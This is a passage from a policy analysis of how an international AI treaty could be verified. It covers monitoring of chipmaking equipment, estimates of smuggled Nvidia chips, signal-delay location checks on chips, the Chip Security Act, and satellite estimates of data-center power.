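| EUV machines, with their optics, lasers and masks | Yes |
| Immersion DUV machines, the most capable older type | Partly; they also make less advanced chips |
| Bonding machines for stacking dies | Partly; makers of flash storage use them too |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | Only the grades for EUV |
| Gases such as tungsten hexafluoride and disilane | No; ordinary fabs use them |
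| Ultrapure water | No; makers of displays and medicines need it as well |

Spare parts are worth tracking because they can help find lithography machines that a state bought years before a treaty, when nobody was keeping a register. These machines wear out, and an order for replacement optics indicates that a particular type of machine is running somewhere. The supplier can then ask the buyer where it is.

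Tracking common materials is useful mainly at plants that inspectors already know about. Thousands of factories buy process gases, so a purchase alone is weak evidence of a hidden fab. But if a declared fab uses enough gas for 12,000 wafers and reports making 10,000, its operator would need to explain the difference. Baker proposes monitoring the procurement of declared fabs for this reason.

Epoch AI found that American export controls do not cover most of the packaging machines that align and bond stacked dies, so companies can sell them to China without a licence. Investor reports give only a rough idea of these sales. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. EV Group, whose machines bond whole wafers, is private and publishes no accounts.

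### Could a state run a secret fab?

A state could make unreported chips by understating the output of a declared factory, by running undeclared machines inside one, or by building a factory in secret. Baker describes ways to detect each, drawn from nuclear inspections. Instruments on the machines or their power supply would record how much they produce. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and monitor everything that leaves the site. To find a secret factory, governments would use satellites and suppliers' sales records, and follow up suspicions with challenge inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that satellites and electricity data could confirm that a factory had shut down.

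A wholly secret fab for leading AI chips is very unlikely today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with a whistleblower programme may be enough to expose one. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, citing the size and complexity of such a fab. They add that even if secret fabs became feasible, the fabs would be easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

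Complexity is the more dependable of the two obstacles. The 1,060 wafers in the worked example amount to about twenty a week over a year, which is closer to the output of a pilot line than to that of a TSMC plant. But even a small line needs a complete set of machines, a source of memory, a packaging plant and engineers who have done the work before, and most countries have none of these.

China has all of them in some form, so it would hardly need a secret fab. At SMIC's forecast capacity, 1,060 wafers is about half a day's production, or 0.15 percent of a year's. Diverting that many from a declared fab would be far cheaper than building a hidden one. Inspectors would therefore do better to focus on the gates and test records of known plants than to look for unknown ones.

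Chinese-made lithography machines would change this assessment most. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put the target at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and noted that China's EUV prototype had made no chips. In October a Chinese start-up demonstrated a 15-watt EUV light source with 90 percent domestic parts, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes as years from being viable. Epoch AI doesn't expect usable Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. A secret fab would become more plausible sooner if a treaty's compute threshold fell so low that older, simpler chips could break it.

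### Lessons from nuclear plants and chemical precursors

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian and military uses and require heavy investment. The record at declared nuclear plants is encouraging, as Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the IAEA learned of the undeclared plants in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies.

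Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that chip inspectors would lack. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can collect with a swab, and a laboratory can use them to work out how the material was processed. The residues in a chip fab would look much the same whether it had made AI chips or phone chips. Physics also fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA knows how large a loss matters. But better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips needed to train a given model, so a margin of error that is harmless this year may not be harmless in three years.

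For materials and equipment, chemical weapons are the closer parallel. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into schedules by risk. The first contains substances with almost no peaceful use, and the third includes some that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts routine inspections, can conduct challenge inspections and oversees the destruction of weapons plants, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes. States have declared 97 such plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so opening secret factories to foreign inspectors has a precedent. A similar schedule for chipmaking could put EUV machines in the strictest class and leave ultrapure water off the list.

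AI chip production looks easier to monitor than chemical weapons production, because many companies can make chemical precursors and a modest plant can turn them into weapons, while nobody can make a modern AI chip in a modest plant. Identifying a violation looks harder, because a nerve agent is illegal in almost anyone's hands, while an AI chip is an ordinary commercial product. An inspector who finds a chip has to establish whether its owner declared it. A right to inspect also isn't worth much if governments are reluctant to use it. No member state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

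The penalties differ too. Members of the convention can suspend a violator's rights under it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose also cutting off a violator's access to chipmaking equipment and components, a much harsher penalty for a country that has to import them.

### When a country makes its own equipment

That sanction loses force as China replaces imports, and foreign governments also lose information. The Dutch government can know the buyer and destination of an advanced machine that ASML exports, but no foreign government has a record of a Chinese toolmaker's sale to a Chinese fab. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own fabs, which could come to rival SMIC's. If Huawei designs the chip, builds the machines and runs the fab, it holds both the seller's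 and the buyer's records, so inspectors can no longer use one to check the other.

Memory may be the next import that China can do without. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese-made HBM alone could then support about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips a year. That is only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, so Epoch AI reasonably concludes that Huawei will not catch up. But it would be enough to build 100 unmonitored clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each year, in violation of a treaty that bans them. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, annual production rises to between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents.

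Export controls contribute to this problem. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of governing AI through compute, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. A government that uses its hold over the supply chain to deny chips to a rival may therefore have less control left for monitoring a later treaty. The controls have also slowed China down, and Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's lag to them.

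China's supply chain is also concentrated. SMIC makes most of the country's advanced logic chips, and CXMT is expected to make most of its HBM, with a smaller company, XMC, making about a tenth as much as CXMT. Inspectors at those companies, Huawei's fabs and the main packaging plants could count nearly all the production that matters. But they would need Beijing's consent to enter, whereas the United States and its allies can obtain sales records from ASML or Samsung without it.

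## Chip smuggling and checks on where chips are

No country yet tracks AI chips from the factory to a registered building. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most advanced chips out of China, and smugglers have tried to get them in. The smugglers' record is the best available evidence of how easily chips go missing when nobody tracks them after the sale.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these export controls. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, and a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A smuggler needs only one of these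 companies to ignore the smuggling or to be a front.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The first detailed estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) draws on press reports of smuggling deals and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which turned up 132 listings for restricted chips. The stocks sellers claimed to hold implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered that figure unreliable.

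They then simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. On the first route, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. On the second, a working cloud company buys large numbers of chips directly from server builders and secretly sends some on. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, but the total could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

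Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts by adding up the chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The total is about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to almost 300,000 H100s. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, which involve the server builder Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The count may be too high, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. But it is more likely to be too low, because it leaves out undiscovered schemes.

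To estimate how much smuggling goes undiscovered, Epoch AI had to guess what share is discovered. It chose a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. If, for example, 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions are genuine, the total is about 190,000 if 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

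Epoch AI made a second estimate from inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers have to advertise. It multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the alleged diversions. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

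Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another figure, "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025, in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This is probably the same Epoch AI estimate counted in physical chips, which has a median of 466,000. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 is closer, but it is in H100-equivalents.

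| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS model | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI, alleged cases only | 2024–25 | 157,000 | 282,000 |
| ChinaTalk model | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI model | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

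Most of the disagreement disappears once the figures cover the same period and use the same unit. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, not far above the CNAS median. Much of the remaining difference comes from the types of chip assumed. CNAS assumed that a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, which are slower than the H100, so its total shrinks when converted to H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's total grows because it assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell models.

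The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of dealers. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about dealers could affect all three.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, uses a more independent method. It compares the chips leaving the supply chain with those installed in known data centers outside China, and concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be 1 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, at 0.84 to 1.5 kilowatts each. The total is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, but it also includes most of 2026, and Epoch AI's own estimates tripled between 2024 and 2025.

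In support, Nanos and colleagues point out that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia creates a mismatch even if every sale is legal. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. Some of these may still be legal, because the US government allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the larger estimate, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

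### What exposed the smugglers

The largest American prosecution for chip smuggling concerns employees of Supermicro. According to Epoch AI, the Justice Department accuses them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it bought. Chip accounting is meant to detect the same kind of discrepancy. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the charges became public.

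In the much smaller Hao Global case, 1,776 H100s probably reached China. This number is firmer because the case ended in a plea deal.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers holding only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are more than a third of the total, but they don't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

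A site visit can fail to stop a sale. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its count, which leaves out failed diversions. Inspectors need to check both that the chips are there and that the owner is entitled to them.

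*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes for chips into China, including purchases by universities. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in the packaging of some shipments, and occasionally inside the servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). This method works only if officials already suspect the right shipment.

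BIS has few people to follow such leads. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the bureau's yearly budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million.

These cases suggest that large schemes eventually come to light, partly because catching a smuggler once often exposes earlier shipments. Late discovery helps prosecutors more than treaty inspectors. The Supermicro indictment came many months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, long enough for a cluster to finish a 100-day training run.

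Nvidia has changed its account of chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, opened with concerns about smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

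Huang (2026) denies in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and says that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true, but Nvidia can build a location check into its chips, which no customs office can do.

### How a reply's delay limits a chip's distance

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals it receives, so someone can fool it by sending false ones. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends measuring signal delay instead. Delay gives a much less precise location than GPS, but it is harder to fake.

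The check begins when a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. The server uses a matching public key to confirm that the right chip signed, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal can outrun light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

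Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so at most 1,000 kilometres of fibre separate the chip from the server. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, because radio links and some new hollow fibres come close to it.

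| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by ordinary fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

If the server is in Singapore, nearly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and mainland China on either assumption. The reply doesn't reveal the chip's exact address, but enforcing an export ban requires little more than knowing that the chip is outside the banned country. The check is much harder near a border. A chip can be shown to be within 100 kilometres of a server only if the whole exchange, including the time the chip takes to sign, lasts no more than a millisecond.

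The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows, so the method can only confirm that a chip is near a server. Verifiers would need trusted servers reasonably close to every large customer.

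This asymmetry also defeats a simple relay. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore is actually in Beijing, a computer in Singapore could receive the chip's challenges. But the computer doesn't have the key, so it must forward each challenge to Beijing and wait for the signature. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so the round trip adds at least 45 milliseconds over ordinary fibre. The computer can't collect signatures in advance, because each challenge is a new random number.

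### Stolen keys and silent chips

A relay fails because the key is in Beijing, so the replies take too long. If somebody extracts the key and copies it to a computer in Singapore, that computer can sign every challenge promptly, and the server will record the chip as present even though it is thousands of kilometres away. The delay measures the distance to the key, which matches the distance to the chip only while the two stay together. Chipmakers therefore need hardware that makes the key hard to extract. They should also give each chip its own key, so that a thief who extracts one can impersonate only one chip.

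The location check could miss many chips that were never stolen. Older models may lack a protected key, and their owners may never install the software. A new export law will not make a chip that is already in China start reporting its position. A chip also cannot reply if its owner has disconnected it from the internet, which some owners do for ordinary security reasons.

An inspector would thus receive a list of chips with confirmed locations and a list of those without. Suppose an exporter has shipped a million chips, smugglers have taken 10,000, and about 2 percent of the rest fail to report their location because they are broken, in storage or offline. The inspector has about 30,000 unconfirmed chips to explain, and two-thirds of them were not smuggled. Grouping them by owner makes the search much easier. If more than a third of one company's chips stopped reporting, as might have happened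 at Megaspeed, that company would stand out.

Location checks work best with a chip registry, which shows which chips should reply and who last reported having them. CNAS proposed both measures: a duty to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, and software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China. An inspector could then trace a missing chip back to the exporter and every later buyer.

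Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. This matters because Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad. The article also argues that tracking is infeasible at scale because chips sit inside complicated infrastructure, but this is less convincing, since a chip on a network can answer a challenge whatever building it is in.

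BIS has begun to control remote use separately. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

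### What the CSET study found about cost

In 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways to locate a chip: sending inspectors to see it, having the owner mail it in, having the owner show it on video, using inventory software, and using geolocation such as GPS or signal delay. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

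The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two methods would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform the other method in any of them. This is a strong result for a simulation with so many uncertain inputs, and it makes sense because once the software and servers exist, another check on a connected chip costs very little, while each visit takes an inspector's time and covers a single site.

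Comparing methods per dollar can still understate the value of inspections, because inspectors can examine chips that are offline and find out why others have stopped responding. CSET therefore recommends signal-delay checks as the main method, with inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. It would let companies start with any method that meets the four criteria.

Feldgoise thinks location checks should deter some smuggling, by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that nobody can know how much. The benefit for a treaty is even less certain, because Chinese-made chips would need the same feature and the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

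### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

American lawmakers have tried to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required exporters to equip advanced AI chips with security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

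The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that signal-delay checks are only one of about four options, and that the department would decide which to require. Another option is "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for visits they can predict, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at very short notice.

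The drafting matters because some of the options are much weaker than others. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations among them. An attestation is only the owner's word, and a smuggler would presumably sign one. If the department accepted attestations alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that front companies already complete.

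The act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Scott, whose approval the act's supporters still needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the negotiated text, published the day before, includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

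The chip industry has questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia was much more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that its representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

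Newsroom America, which summarised the interview, adds that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to a request to confirm the story, so the public has only Foster's word for the conversation. Other evidence makes the claim itself plausible. In 2025 independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). IAPS likewise found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap.

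Nvidia also announced a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. At the time Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A year later Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". That statement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible, but a tool designed for willing customers may fail if the chips' owner tries to fake their location.

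The company also objects on grounds of trust, and has opposed controls built into its chips with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that a location check would show a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models or data on it. Data center operators already record more than that, including each chip's temperature and power use. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of spyware, although outsiders can learn something about the owner from even a rough location. It doesn't settle whether new code that handles secret keys might have flaws hackers could exploit.

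Unlike a kill switch, a location check only reports where a chip is and cannot turn it off. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. That would come much closer to what Nvidia says it fears, because whoever controlled the licences could decide which chips run.

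## Finding data centers by satellite image, heat and electricity use

A chip that is missing from the registry and doesn't respond to location checks must still sit in a building, use electricity and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and data centers. A government that suspects a rival would probably start with satellites, since it can use them without the rival's permission.

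### What a data center looks like from above

From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse, since both are large buildings with flat, often pale roofs, but the equipment outside is different. A rack of current AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 10 for an ordinary rack, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The machinery that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where a satellite can photograph it. A warehouse would instead have lorries and loading bays around its edges.

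Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because many other buildings have one of the three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, describes how each looks in the images and what can confuse the viewer.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
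|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks or rows with a few large round fans | Some large commercial buildings have them too |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines |
| Backup generators | Rows of pale boxes without fans | They have few distinctive features |
| Substation | A grey slab with transformers and cables | It may be indoors, as often in China, or serve a neighbour |
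| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none and buy power from a distant plant |

An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise most of this equipment. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which show cleared land and new buildings but not fans. Analysts can use the free images to decide where to buy sharper ones. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched the county for freshly cleared land. It then zoomed in on the buildings there and matched them to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

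Without a tip like that, the search area is far larger. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so photographing a country of a million square kilometres once would cost at least $15 million. A government could afford that, but analysts would still have to examine every image, and clouds would hide part of the country.

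Repeated satellite images show how construction is progressing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first land clearing at a site in Nebraska to November 2021. It estimates that the first building began operating in April 2024, the second in November 2024 and the third in June 2026. Cleared land nearby suggests two more buildings, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. Inspectors watching the site would have had more than two years' warning before the first chips ran, but they would have much less if a project moved into an existing building.

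Sometimes an image also shows whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data center in Inner Mongolia partly by checking whether its fans are spinning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May the fans were spinning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI judged that the building was in use. The method required no help from Huawei, but the site was never secret, since an official ceremony had marked the start of construction.

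### From fans to megawatts and chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it is a good clue to power use, and power in turn indicates computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. An analyst measures these in the image and then calculates:

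IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds the power used for cooling and other overheads, usually 20 to 40 percent.

At Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures for cooling capacity match closely, but they don't show how much power the chips use. Epoch AI's figure for each finished building at the site is only 79 MW of IT power, so the towers may have a lot of spare capacity.

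Specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. The model's estimates have so far been closer than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those figures, so the comparison is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI says more cautiously that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

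Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a large error. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of AI chips, but the model can't assess them because they have no obvious fans outside. Other evidence can correct such errors. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW.

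The next step is to convert power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

Suppose a site's cooling equipment implies 100 MW of IT power. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of server and network power, so the site could hold about 69,000 H100s. If the power estimate is off by a factor of two, the number could be anywhere from 34,000 to 138,000.

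The image also doesn't show which chips are inside. Horinger has about 48,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW, while Colossus 2 has about 118,000. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner bought in the previous quarter, but a covert project's owner and purchases would be unknown. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of two, and the chips could be as inefficient as Horinger's or as efficient as Colossus 2's, the 100 MW site might hold between 24,000 and 237,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is imprecise, but even the lowest figure would justify a challenge inspection under a treaty that banned undeclared clusters of 10,000.

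### Two sites compared with the public record

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites with what companies and a local utility had published. The study shows what images add to public statements, but it is not an independent check of Epoch AI's methods, because the analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's map.

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the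 date for the initial phase.

The earliest Ajman image may matter most for a search. Taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, it shows two fenced yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst who didn't know about the plan would have had no reason to suspect a data center.

The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, the predecessor of Colossus 2. The analyst identified three substations. The utility had published a capacity of 8 MW for one and 150 MW for another, and the analyst inferred about 150 MW for the third because it was roughly the same size as the second. According to the utility, the first two were supplying 8 and 142 MW, and the third would add 150. The inference was good, but it relied on the utility's figures. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to check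 it closely.

Pictures were more decisive in a dispute over gas turbines at Colossus. The federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting turbines is much easier than estimating megawatts, and residents could compare the count with the number in the permit.

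Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they don't readily show the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that no ordinary image shows the chips, but replies that images can verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Epoch AI's results support this for sites with a known owner and visible cooling, but Heim and Pilz's objection about chips still holds when the owner is unknown. The federation also agrees with the sceptics that images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, which matters more for covert projects.

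### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Epoch AI's map covered 13 large American sites when it opened in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or about 15 percent. The map did not show where the other 85 percent were.

The map has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026, and Epoch AI put the share at 46 percent on 3 December. The 90 percent range is 30 to 79 percent, so at least a fifth of the compute is probably still missing.

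Neither the 15 nor the 46 percent is a detection rate for hidden sites, because Epoch AI finds most sites through news, company announcements and existing databases, and their owners aren't hiding them. It also prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of the missing compute is probably in ordinary data centers that it hasn't tried to map. The 99 sites now covered average about 159 MW of IT power. It is impressive that a small research group has mapped nearly half of the world's AI compute from public sources, but this is little evidence that it could find a secret 10 MW site.

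### Searching a million buildings

Software could examine far more images than people can. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is the best-known attempt in the treaty literature, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it to conclude that satellites can find sites above 10 MW. They report that the classifier recognised every data center in the sample above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

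Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample contained, and the perfect score is stronger evidence if there were many. If there were only 10, a classifier that finds 74 percent of large sites would still have a 5 percent chance of finding them all. With 100 sites, it would have to find 97 percent of large sites to have the same chance. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit depends on this single analysis and assumes that nobody has disguised the site.

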